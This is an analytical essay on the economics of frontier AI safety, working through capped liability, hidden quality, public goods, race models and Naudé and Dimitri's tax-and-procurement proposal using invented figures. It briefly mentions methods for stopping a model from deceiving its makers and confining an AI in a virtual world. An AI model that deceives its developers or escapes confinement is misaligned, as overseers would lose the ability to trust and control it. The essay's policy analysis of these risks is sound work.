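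Capped loss also affects whether a firm builds a risky system at all. Suppose the model in the invented example would earn the firm $30 billion and benefit no one else. Without the safety work, the firm expects to lose 2% of $800 billion, or $16 billion, so it goes ahead. The expected loss to society is $100 billion. Even with the safety work, the expected harm is $50 billion, which is more than the model would earn, so it would be better not to build it.

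Shavell explains why a firm won't want to buy insurance. Full cover for the example's accident would cost $100 billion at a fair price (2% of $5 trillion), and $84 billion of that would pay for harm the firm would never have had to pay for itself. A government could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer could see how careful the firm was, the safety work would halve the premium and save $50 billion, so the firm would do it. But Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that compulsory cover weakens the incentive to be careful when insurers can't observe care, and that financial requirements can also keep out firms with few assets whose work is worthwhile. A more basic problem is that insurers can't pay more than they are worth either.

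The calculations so far assume strict liability, where a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing. If courts counted the $10 billion of work as proper care, the firm would do the work, because skipping it would mean an expected loss of $16 billion. But courts would have to know what proper care is for a technology that its makers don't fully understand.

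*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that firms with capped losses can sometimes take too much precaution when precautions make accidents less likely, but not when they only make accidents less severe. One reason is that if an accident bankrupts the firm, the money it spent on safety is no longer available to pay damages, so its victims bear part of the expense. In the example, this lowers the firm's real cost of the safety work from $10 billion to $9.9 billion, which isn't enough to change its decision.

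Capped loss is at work if a richer firm would do more for safety. A larger fine after the accident would achieve nothing, so the government has to act beforehand, through a charge on risk, compulsory insurance, a subsidy or a rule. Lawfare, a legal publication, points out that capped loss also leaves victims without full compensation, and a charge fixes that only if the government sets the money aside for them.

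### Hidden quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, explained how a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers, using the example of used cars. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a bad one (a "lemon") will pay only what an average car is worth. That is too little for some owners of good cars, so they stop selling. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market. In the worst case nobody trades, even though there are buyers who would pay a fair price for a good car.

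The same can happen to claims about safety. Suppose the developer's customers would together pay $3 billion more for the safer system, because the accident would hurt some of them too. If they could check the developer's safety claim, the firm would gain $8 billion plus $3 billion from safety work that costs $10 billion, so it would do the work. If they can't check, a firm that makes the claim without doing the work gets the same $3 billion. The extra money then gives no firm a reason to do the work, and customers stop paying it once they realize this.

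A test for false claims helps only if it catches enough of them. If the test catches a share *q* of false claims, and a firm that is caught loses only the $3 billion, then doing the work honestly brings in $3 billion × *q* more than lying does. The firm needs another $2 billion to go ahead, so *q* has to be above two-thirds. A test that catches half of false claims would not change this firm's decision. If firms that were caught also had to pay a fine, a weaker test would be enough.

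AI differs from used cars in two ways that make the problem worse. First, a car's owner usually knows if it is a lemon, but a developer may not know whether its model is safe, so forcing it to reveal what it knows is not always enough. Second, someone who buys a bad car finds out within months, so a dealer who sells lemons at least loses repeat business, but a model with a small, hidden chance of causing a catastrophe may look fine for years.

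Sellers can signal quality with a guarantee, which is convincing because it costs the seller of a bad product more than the seller of a good one. Moreira Tomei and colleagues report that, to keep up sales, some AI providers have promised customers unlimited indemnities, which cover the customer's losses. That is good evidence that buyers worry about quality they can't see. But a firm worth $800 billion can't cover unlimited losses. Because its own loss is capped, its guarantee is least convincing for the worst accidents, and doesn't cover bystanders.

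If the failure is hidden quality, a developer will say that its safety work doesn't sell, and its customers will say that they want safety but can't tell who has it. They can both be right. The remedy is better evidence, through tests, audits, disclosure and penalties for false claims. A government also needs this evidence before it can correct the other failures, because it can't charge for risk or reward safety that it can't measure.

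### Safety knowledge that rivals can copy

In the 1950s, American carmakers liked to say that safety doesn't sell. According to AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation*, Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956, and its safety campaign gave it no advantage over its competitors. Three years later, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt and in effect gave the design away. *Catalytic Regulation* argues that this was good business because Volvo had seen that customers cared about safety. That may have been true of seat belts, which drivers can see and which protect the drivers themselves, but a method for stopping an AI model from deceiving its makers is much harder to show to a customer.

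Suppose the $10 billion in the example pays for a general method that three rivals could copy for free, each cutting its own risk from 2% to 1%. Society's gain rises from $50 billion to about $200 billion, but the firm that pays still gains only $8 billion, so it still won't fund the method alone. If the four developers split the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 billion for something worth $8 billion to it. Any two of them could also share the cost and come out ahead, but each would gain even more by waiting for others to pay.

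A patent would let the inventor charge for the method, but some rivals might then do without it, and society benefits most if they all use it. Joint funding (if competition law allows it), public research grants and prizes that require publication are better suited to the problem. The test of whether they are needed is whether the work would be worth doing if all the developers were one company. In this case, a merged company would pay $10 billion and gain $32 billion. A guardrail that fits only one developer's model would fail this test, as would a secret method, at least until it leaks.

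*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) likewise asks which AI-related goods meet the definition of a public good before applying the idea to safety. The question is useful because different parts of safety need different kinds of cooperation. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Wulfsohn (2016) used a classification by the economist Scott Barrett to work out what governments would need to do if they were developing superintelligent AI themselves. He grouped the technical problems in the same category as asteroid defense, which a single country or coalition can provide for everyone and may well find worthwhile. He compared not seizing the benefits of AI for one's own country to not using nuclear weapons, which works only if every country holds back.

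The same distinction applies to companies. One well-funded team might find a method that makes models safer, but one careless developer that ignores it could still cause an accident. Public money can pay for the discovery, while getting every developer to use the method may take a rule or a charge, particularly if it slows them down in a race.

### Changing one number at a time

The table changes one thing in the invented example at a time, leaving the cost of the safety work at $10 billion. Gains are in billions of dollars, before subtracting that cost.

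| What changes | Firm's gain | Society's gain | Does the firm do the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 50 | No |
| The accident does $800bn of harm | 8 | 8 | No, and it is right not to |
| The accident does $20tn of harm | 8 | 200 | No |
| Courts charge the firm for a tenth of the harm | 5 | 50 | No |
| The firm can lose $400bn | 4 | 50 | No |
| The firm can lose $1.4tn | 14 | 50 | Yes |
| The firm can lose $5tn | 50 | 50 | Yes |
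| The work cuts the risk by 0.1 points | 0.8 | 5 | No, and it is right not to |
| Customers pay $3bn more for safety they can check | 11 | 50 | Yes |
| Three rivals copy the method | 8 | 200 | No |

For a single firm, the largest failure is the cap on its losses. Removing the cap would raise the firm's gain from the project by $42 billion, while letting customers check its claims would raise it by $3 billion. This assumes courts would hold the firm responsible. If they didn't, the firm would lose only business, and making it richer would do little for the victims. If the method is easy to copy, the public-good problem can be even larger, though sharing the cost would be enough to get the project done.

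Almost any correction would change the firm's decision in this example, because the numbers chosen leave it only $2 billion short. If the same work cost $30 billion, it would still be well worth doing for society, but the firm would be $22 billion short. The extra $3 billion from customers would not change its decision.

The cap may also become less of a problem as developers grow. In the example, a firm that could lose more than $1 trillion would do the work. But more capable models can probably do more harm, so the potential damage may grow as fast as the companies.

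The table leaves out delay, which has a large effect. If the accident would come 20 years later and the firm discounts future money at 10% a year, its $8 billion gain is worth only about $1.2 billion today. A government that discounts at 2% would still value society's gain at about $34 billion. Shareholders who plan to sell before anyone notices the danger have even less reason to care about the accident.

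### Developers want to survive too

These calculations assume the firm cares only about money. But the people who own and run it also want to stay alive, and an accident that killed everyone would kill them too, so we might expect them not to take that risk for a little more profit.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) allows a rough estimate of this. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the accident in the example would kill everyone and the firm has 5,000 employees, the safety work is worth another $500 million to them. That brings the firm's total gain to $8.5 billion, still below the cost. Rich owners might pay much more. Four founders with $50 billion each, who would each give up 1% of their fortune to avoid a 1% risk of death, would together supply the missing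 $2 billion.

So the wish to survive could well change the firm's decision, but it closes very little of the gap, because an accident that kills everyone does far more than $5 trillion of harm. At $100,000 each, the 340 million people in the United States alone would value the safety work at $34 trillion. In the original example, the wish to survive hardly matters. If all $5 trillion of harm consisted of deaths, valued at $10 million each, about one person in 16,000 would die, and the safety work would be worth about $6 to each employee.

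AI Impacts gives other reasons why people who want humanity to survive might still take the risk. Somebody who could cancel a large AI project may think there is only a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one, while cancelling it would certainly damage their career. They may also expect a rival to build the same thing anyway. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, argues that destroying the world is bad for the person who does it, but that the prospect of their own death deters people less than the deaths of eight billion others should.

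The objection is strongest for chief executives, because they decide how much of the budget goes to safety, whereas an engineer who quits can be replaced. But a chief executive's decision depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. One who puts the risk at a tenth of its true level will spend as if survival were worth a tenth as much, and people who think the risk is very high are less likely to want the job.

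## How a race between developers makes safety cost more

A chief executive who thinks AGI is very dangerous may still not slow down, because a rival could build it anyway. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote both men in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so difficult.

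A race is a competition in which being first brings a large reward, so a developer that delays is less likely to get it. A developer that stops alone gives up its chance at the reward and removes only its own part of the danger. If three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk is about 6%. If one stops, the risk is still about 4%, and the people who stopped are exposed to it like everyone else.

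### Skimping to win

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability *s*; otherwise it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if another team's does, so *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

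If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, lowering safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, so lowering safety also adds ε/*n* to the risk of disaster. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero once μ reaches *en*.

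With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams produce 80%. When μ is higher, ability matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety. Doubling μ cuts the risk to zero with two teams and to 60% with five. The risk is also lower when teams are less bothered by losing.

The risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, μ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give no risk if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows its own capability, and 42% if each also knows the other's. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that can see a close rival behind it cuts safety to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner of a large field is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need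 to skimp on safety.

These results depend on the assumption that safety always slows a team down. Safety work that also improves a product, such as training an AI system on people's ratings, need not lower a team's score. In the race model, a disaster is also equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. If a disaster ruined only the team that caused it, losing the race would look better by comparison, and teams would take more care. The model also has each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond to what a rival does.

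### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed brings AGI sooner and improves a firm's chance of reaching it first, but leaves less for safety and so raises the chance of disaster. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a disaster would hurt every firm, whoever caused it.

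Their first result is that fragmentation, which means splitting the industry's resources among more firms, raises both the industry's total speed and the chance that AGI brings disaster once it arrives. A firm with no rivals gains from speed only by getting AGI sooner, but a firm with rivals also improves its chance of getting AGI first, so it moves resources from safety to speed.

This result assumes that the industry's total resources are fixed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power. If each lab's system also adds a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs may put a smaller share of their computing power into research as more labs join. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because there are more dangerous systems.

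Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when there are fewer than a critical number of them. Above that number, they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that this happens because a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

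A much simpler model than theirs, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gains $2 trillion if there is no disaster, a disaster costs each firm and its owners $1 trillion, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With *n* equally matched firms, each expects to gain 0.6 × $2 trillion/*n* and to lose 0.4 × $1 trillion. Each firm's expected net gain is $200 billion with two firms and zero with three, and with four firms each expects a net loss of $100 billion.

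The four firms would all be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the other three carry on at the same risk expects to lose $400 billion, because it can still suffer the disaster and can no longer win the prize. So it stays in. (In the paper the risk rises with the number of firms, which makes adding firms even worse than it is here.)

Making the disaster worse doesn't change this. If it cost each firm $2 trillion, a firm would expect to lose $500 billion by racing and $800 billion by dropping out. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms race despite a negative expected value, and finds that this region grows with the shared damage. Liability that falls only on the firm responsible does discourage racing, but with the figures above, the extra penalty would have to reach $3 trillion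 to make dropping out as good as staying in, and a firm may not have that much to lose.

Whether a firm should leave the race depends largely on how much danger its exit would remove. If leaving cut the chance of disaster from 40% to less than 10%, it would be the better choice even for a selfish firm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the claim that racing is the best choice whatever the other side does, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a developer that speeds up creates some of the competition it is worried about.

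In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster if the number of firms is below the critical number, but raises the risk if it is above. A plausible explanation is that firms that expect to gain from AGI are impatient for it. More resources shorten the wait, so these firms have less reason to rush and can spend more on safety. Firms that expect to lose want AGI to come later, so they slow down a little, but they have less reason to do so if AGI is coming soon anyway. A subsidy for computing power could therefore make AGI safer in an industry with few firms and more dangerous in one with many.

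For the same reason, limits on computing power do not always help. Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. In practice, it is hard to tell whether an industry is above or below the critical number, because that depends on how likely a disaster is and how much the firms would lose in it.

### A prize in the invented example

The example so far has assumed that the firm loses nothing by being late. Its safety work costs $10 billion and is worth $8 billion to it, so the firm loses $2 billion by doing the work. Now suppose that the first firm to reach AGI wins a prize worth $2 trillion. This firm has a 30% chance of winning, which accounts for $600 billion of its $800 billion value. The safety work takes two months, which lowers that chance to 25%.

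Five percentage points of a $2 trillion prize are worth $100 billion. The safety work therefore costs the firm $110 billion in all, and the shortfall rises from $2 billion to $102 billion.

Most of this extra cost is a transfer to the firm's rivals. They gain the 5 points it gives up, which makes their owners an expected $100 billion richer. Society loses only if AGI arrives later or a worse developer controls it.

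The delay is at most two months, and it matters only in the 30% of cases where the firm would have won. At a discount rate of 2% a year, it costs about $2 billion if the prize is the whole value of AGI. If AGI is worth ten times as much to everyone together, the delay costs about $20 billion. Society's net gain from the safety work would then fall from $40 billion to $20 billion, so the work would still be worthwhile. Who wins could also matter. If the rivals would run a risk one percentage point higher with the winning system, raising their chance of building it by 5 points adds $2.5 billion of expected harm.

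A government that wanted to persuade this one firm to do the safety work would have to offer it at least $102 billion, mostly to make up for what it would lose to rivals. If every developer had to do the same work and accept the same delay, none would lose ground to the others, and each would again be only $2 billion short. If developers outside the government's reach would pick up a fifth of the chance that the firm gives up, the shortfall would be $22 billion.

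Gan makes a similar distinction in a model with three labs. A lab gains from another month of delay because it reduces the danger, which Gan measures as cumulative hazard (for small risks, roughly the probability of catastrophe). A racing lab accepts the delay only if it reduces this hazard by at least

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, *N* is the number of labs, π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term is the ordinary discount for waiting. The second arises because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and the third because a lab that waits loses part of the prize to its rivals. In Gan's main case the terms are 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points. If the labs chose a speed together, they would face only the first term, because delaying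 together doesn't change who wins.

With these numbers, racing labs take 18 months to go from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that outperforms the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose κ so that racing labs would use half their computing power on research, so the third term is large mostly by assumption. Competition for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, competition's share is 44%.

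The model also suggests that governments need to limit speed as well as require more safety work. When safety's share of computing power rises from 5% to 25%, going fast becomes less dangerous, so the labs race faster. The chance of catastrophe still drops from 75% to about 54%, but also setting a common speed limit lowers it to about 4%. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The voluntary agreement covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

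### When rivals can see each other slow down

Real developers watch each other and change their plans. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that advance until they decide to stop for good, and each sees at once when the other stops. Eventually the danger of continuing outweighs the profit from getting ahead of a rival that has stopped. If one firm stops at this point, the other has no reason to go on. Both know this and prefer that both stop, so they coordinate and neither goes further.

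This fails if news of a stop travels slowly. A firm that stops may then remain exposed to its rival's risk-taking for a long time, and racing until there is a disaster can become an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone. The same can happen if each firm suspects the other will never stop. Learning of a stop sooner doesn't always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

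In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race if the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low. If the danger is high, they slow down to match safety research without any government forcing them to, and at levels in between, either outcome is possible. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

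Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger because the teams in their model choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them. Fudenberg and Koh's firms, however, can use what they learn to reward restraint and respond to cheating. It is probably more useful for a government to verify whether developers are keeping to an agreed pace than to publish a ranking of who is ahead.

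Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms, which makes coordination easier. Their results also differ from those in *Strategic Preemption* on whether greater danger slows a race. A firm can be expected to hold back from a dangerous race if doing so leads its rival to hold back too, but not if the rival will carry on regardless. RAND concludes from its race model that incentives will favor acceleration until developers and governments have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

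Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model of three labs, competitors do so only partly. When one lab nearly stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of their computing power spent on such research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction a common limit would achieve.

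### What developers have said and done

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first safety policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a "collective action problem", in which the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace if one developer paused while others carried on. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

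The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some of the policy's commitments apply only when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and the July 2026 version still has an appendix on them. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models would behave this way if it wanted to stop, but only together with its rivals. But a company that just found its old promise inconvenient could give the same explanation. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so the revision shows only what the company expected a race to do to it.

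In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development.

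The chief executives' statements are what one would expect from people who would rather not be racing, but they are also easy to make. Bueno de Mesquita points out that firms may support common rules because the rules reduce the pressure to keep up with rivals, so their support need not be public-spirited. Some critics think government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. A developer would be more convincing if it accepted outside checks on its own speed before its rivals had agreed to any.

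The pauses of 2026 are harder to dismiss as talk. Anthropic delayed its training run and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a binding agreement. If racing were the best choice whatever rivals did, neither company would have held back.

More complicated race models can accommodate them. A developer with a comfortable lead risks little by pausing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more care the further ahead it is. A short pause may also cost relatively little. If it lowers the invented firm's chance at the prize by a tenth of a percentage point, it costs $2 billion, compared with $100 billion for 5 points. The AI models could also have hurt the companies themselves, so some of the benefit of waiting was private.

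OpenAI's decision also affected sales more than research. A developer that doesn't release a model gives up revenue, but it can stay in the race by using the model internally to build the next one. Delaying training, as Anthropic did, is a more serious sacrifice, although METR found that the company's development had sped up overall.

The length of future pauses would be better evidence. The race models predict that a developer will wait only until a rival is about to catch up. If it keeps waiting after a rival has overtaken it, it must care about something other than the prize, or think the prize is worth much less than $2 trillion.

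## The contest model that recommends taxing and buying AGI

In *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (2018; journal version 2020), Naudé and Dimitri took up the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and asked how a government could change the race. They recommend both taxing AGI and using public money to buy a friendly one. They use "AGI" in a stronger sense than usual, because the first team to build one gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.

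The paper treats the race as an all-pay contest, in which everyone pays to take part but only the winner gets the prize. Lobbying for a government contract is similar, since the losing companies don't get their lobbyists' fees back.

### Who enters the race

Suppose a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*. The team's chance of building AGI is

a·x/(b + x + y).

Here *a*, between 0 and 1, is the best chance the team could ever have with its present knowledge and technology, and *b* measures how hard the research is. If *b* is above zero, a team can fail even without a rival. Each unit of investment costs *c*, and the prize is worth 1, so the team's expected profit is its chance of winning minus *cx*. (These letters have nothing to do with the ones in the earlier models.)

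Naudé and Dimitri assume that each team wants the best possible chance of winning, and cares about profit only in that it refuses to make an expected loss. More investment always improves its chance, so it keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. That happens when

x + y = a/c − b.

A team's competition coefficient, a/c − b, is the total investment by both teams at which that team just breaks even.

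If *a* = 0.5, *b* = 2 and *c* = 0.1, the team's coefficient is 0.5/0.1 − 2 = 3. A rival with the same *a* and *b* but a higher unit cost of 0.125 has a coefficient of 2. The rival can avoid a loss only if the two teams invest no more than 2 in total, but the first team is willing to invest up to 3 by itself. So the rival stays out, the first team invests 3, and its chance of building AGI is 0.5 × 3/5, or 30%. By the same reasoning, with any number of teams, only the one with the highest coefficient invests, unless several tie for the highest.

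If the prize is worth $2 trillion, as in the invented example, this team spends $600 billion on a 30% chance of winning it. That chance is worth $600 billion, so the team's spending on the race uses up its whole value. The firm in the invented example also had a 30% chance, but the value of that chance remained part of the firm's market value.

Naudé and Dimitri conclude that an AGI race will never have very many teams, perhaps half a dozen. They find this reassuring because Armstrong and colleagues thought races with many teams were dangerous. They point out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Only Google is now among the main frontier developers, so patents were a poor guide to who would race. Half a dozen was a decent guess at the number of teams, but it doesn't come from Naudé and Dimitri's model, which predicts one team unless there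 is a tie.

The prediction also depends on what teams want. If the stronger team maximizes profit and has no rival, it invests only √(ab/c) − b, or 1.16, which leaves room for the weaker team to enter. If the weaker team still maximizes its chance of winning, it invests 1.2 and the stronger team cuts back to 0.8. The weaker team is then more likely to win, with a 15% chance against 10%. If both maximize profit, the weaker team invests about 0.44 and the stronger about 1.05. A leader that maximizes profit still runs alone, and at a profit, if its rival's coefficient is 1.16 or less. To keep out a closer rival, it has to invest more than it would with no rival. Investing 2 keeps out the weaker team in this example and leaves the leader an expected profit of 5% of the prize. OpenAI's large losses don't show that it puts winning before profit, since a company that wants profit must also spend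 money on research before it earns any.

### Taxing the winner

The government announces in advance that it will tax the team that builds AGI, at the rate

t = 1 − f,

where *f*, between 0 and 1, is the friendliness score the government gives the AGI. A perfectly friendly AGI scores 1 and pays nothing. The worst possible one scores 0 and loses the entire prize. The team now expects to keep only a share 1 − *t* of what it wins, so its coefficient falls to (1 − t)a/c − b. With the same numbers as before, and no rival waiting to take over:

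| Friendliness score | Tax rate | Investment | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 2 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 1 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 0% |

Investment stops when the tax rate *t* reaches 1 − bc/a, which is 60% here. A team that maximizes profit stops investing at the same rate, though it invests less at every lower rate. So the cutoff doesn't depend on the odd assumption about what teams want.

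The tax has an advantage over liability. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so damages above that amount add no further deterrence. The tax is a share of the prize, so the winner can pay it out of the prize, and the limit on a company's losses doesn't weaken the tax as long as the government can collect it.

Naudé and Dimitri briefly consider banning work on AGI and dismiss the idea as infeasible. But a 60% tax would have the same effect on this team as a ban, and a government that couldn't enforce a ban might well have trouble enforcing the tax.

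A more serious problem is that no team in the model chooses *f*. A team whose AGI would score 0.6 can invest less or drop out, but it can't raise its score by spending more on safety. The tax therefore makes AGI less likely without making it safer. The tax could still be worth doing, because if the AGI would be dangerous, cutting its chance of being built from 30% to 17% is a large gain. But that is a reason to discourage AGI, whereas the paper presents the tax as a way to get a friendlier one.

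### A second prize that speeds up the race

Naudé and Dimitri also propose a second prize, for an advanced AI that falls short of AGI. Let α be the value of this prize as a fraction of the main one. A team's chance of winning only the second prize is d·x/(b + x + y), where *d* plays the same role as *a* does for AGI. The team then invests as if its *a* had risen to a + αd.

If α = 0.2 and *d* = 0.5, that sum is 0.6 and the coefficient rises from 3 to 0.6/0.1 − 2 = 4. The team invests 4, and its chance of AGI rises from 30% to 0.5 × 4/6, or 33%. It has another 33% chance of the second prize. The team invests more because complete failure has become much less likely, so a measure meant to make AGI safe speeds up its development.

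In the paper's formulas, the second prize is equivalent to a negative tax of αd/a, which with these numbers is a 20% subsidy for AGI. If the government follows both recommendations and also taxes AGI at 20%, the two measures cancel out and investment returns to 3. With the second prize in place, stopping the team altogether takes a tax of 80% instead of 60%.

Naudé and Dimitri know about this effect. In a column for general readers, they wrote that an intermediate prize should improve the quality of AGI but would also make it more likely, and so make public control more urgent. They have three reasons for wanting the prize anyway:

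- It raises the amount a team must invest to compete, so fewer teams can afford to.
- Teams that invest more should build a better AGI.
- A government that pays can set conditions.

The argument about the number of teams doesn't fit the model, because only one team invests even without the second prize. An open prize also helps the rival by raising its coefficient from 2 to 2.8, though that is still too low for it to enter. The rival's inefficiency already kept it out, and only the stronger team's extra spending pushes it further from entering.

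The model doesn't support the argument about quality either, since investment affects only whether AGI appears, not how safe it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' later model supports the argument better, because there extra resources make AGI safer if there are few enough firms. Money from public purchases might have the same effect, though the contest model can't show this.

That leaves the conditions, which I think are the best of the three reasons.

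 A contract can require a safety feature, and a prize open to anyone can't.

In the paper, the same investment leads to both prizes, so rewarding one always encourages pursuit of the other. The second prize would slow the race if it instead drew people and computing power away from AGI. A government might achieve this by offering to buy medical systems that need quite different research.

The second prize would also be very expensive. If AGI is worth $2 trillion, a prize worth 0.2 of that is $400 billion. *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2021) cites a figure of more than €2 trillion a year for all purchases by public authorities in the European Union, so the prize would equal very roughly a sixth of a year's purchasing.

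### Buying AGI, and nearly nationalizing it

Public purchasing is the practical way to pay a second prize. Naudé and Dimitri mean the public purchasing of innovation, where a government pays for research on a product that nobody sells yet. The government could require limits on an AI's autonomy, or ask developers to build values into it. It could also require them to run the AI in a virtual world first. The paper takes this last idea from the philosopher David Chalmers, who doubted that such confinement would hold.

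They would also have governments buy complementary technologies, such as ones that enhance human intelligence, so that people can better live alongside AGI. In their column they add that purchasing could help cover the high initial cost of research on friendly AGI and spread knowledge about AI more widely. A government can also ask companies to work together on a contract, which would reduce competition between them.

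Naudé and Dimitri think a coalition of governments, such as the European Union, should lead AGI development rather than leave it to private companies, because a single successful AGI could serve every country. They accept that this amounts to nationalizing AGI. A very high tax has much the same effect because it takes away the private prize. Their preferred policy, led by the coalition, combines a high tax on an unfriendly AGI with public purchasing of a friendly one. They expect this to make misuse less likely and to stop a private monopoly from keeping all the gains.

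Public ownership would weaken the profit motive, but governments also race each other. A European project would not stop an American or Chinese one, and might make both hurry. The model can't be used to judge whether a public team would be more careful than a private one, because it includes no public team and doesn't let teams choose how careful to be.

Naudé and Dimitri want purchasing to make AI development more transparent, but they cite Armstrong and colleagues' warning that a race becomes more dangerous as teams learn about each other's capabilities. A purchasing contract could avoid some of this danger by having developers disclose a system's capabilities to the government but not to rivals.

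Naudé and Dimitri's fourth policy, after the second prize, public purchasing and the tax, is to change patent law. An AGI might make inventions of its own, and if its owner could patent them all, being first would be worth even more. They leave the details to future research, but their formulas suggest that if patents made up 40% of the prize, refusing them would reduce investment by roughly as much as a 40% tax, but would raise no revenue. Refusing patents would also penalize friendly and unfriendly AGI equally, and the owner could keep many of the inventions secret instead.

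### Letting a safe team compete

A small change, not in Naudé and Dimitri's paper, lets the tax reward safety. Suppose two teams both have *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 2. One skimps on safety and has a unit cost of 0.1. The other builds a fully safe AGI (*f* = 1), so it pays no tax, but its unit cost is 0.15.

The safe team's coefficient is 0.5/0.15 − 2 = 1.33. Without a tax, the unsafe team's coefficient is 3, so it is the only team that competes. A tax at rate *t* lowers the unsafe team's coefficient to 5(1 − *t*) − 2, which drops below 1.33 once *t* exceeds one third. The safe team then displaces the unsafe one, invests 1.33 and has a 20% chance of building AGI.

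At a 40% tax, the original model gives a 17% chance of an unsafe AGI and no chance of a safe one. With the safe team waiting to enter, the same tax gives a 20% chance of a safe AGI and no chance of an unsafe one. The difference comes entirely from having a safer alternative that the tax can favor.

The tax has to take away more than a third of the prize because cutting corners makes each unit of investment a third cheaper. If safety raised the safe team's unit cost to 0.25, its coefficient would be zero and it would never invest. A tax could still stop the unsafe team, but nobody would build a safe AGI instead.

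Public purchasing can help here if only safe teams are eligible. If the safe team alone can win the second prize from before, its coefficient rises to 0.6/0.15 − 2 = 2, and the tax needs to exceed 20% rather than 33%. The two policies then work together, whereas in the original model they partly cancel out.

The switch from one team to the other is less sudden if both maximize profit. Without a tax, the unsafe team accounts for about 92% of total investment. A 40% tax lowers its share to about 33%, which helps a lot but leaves some chance of an unsafe AGI.

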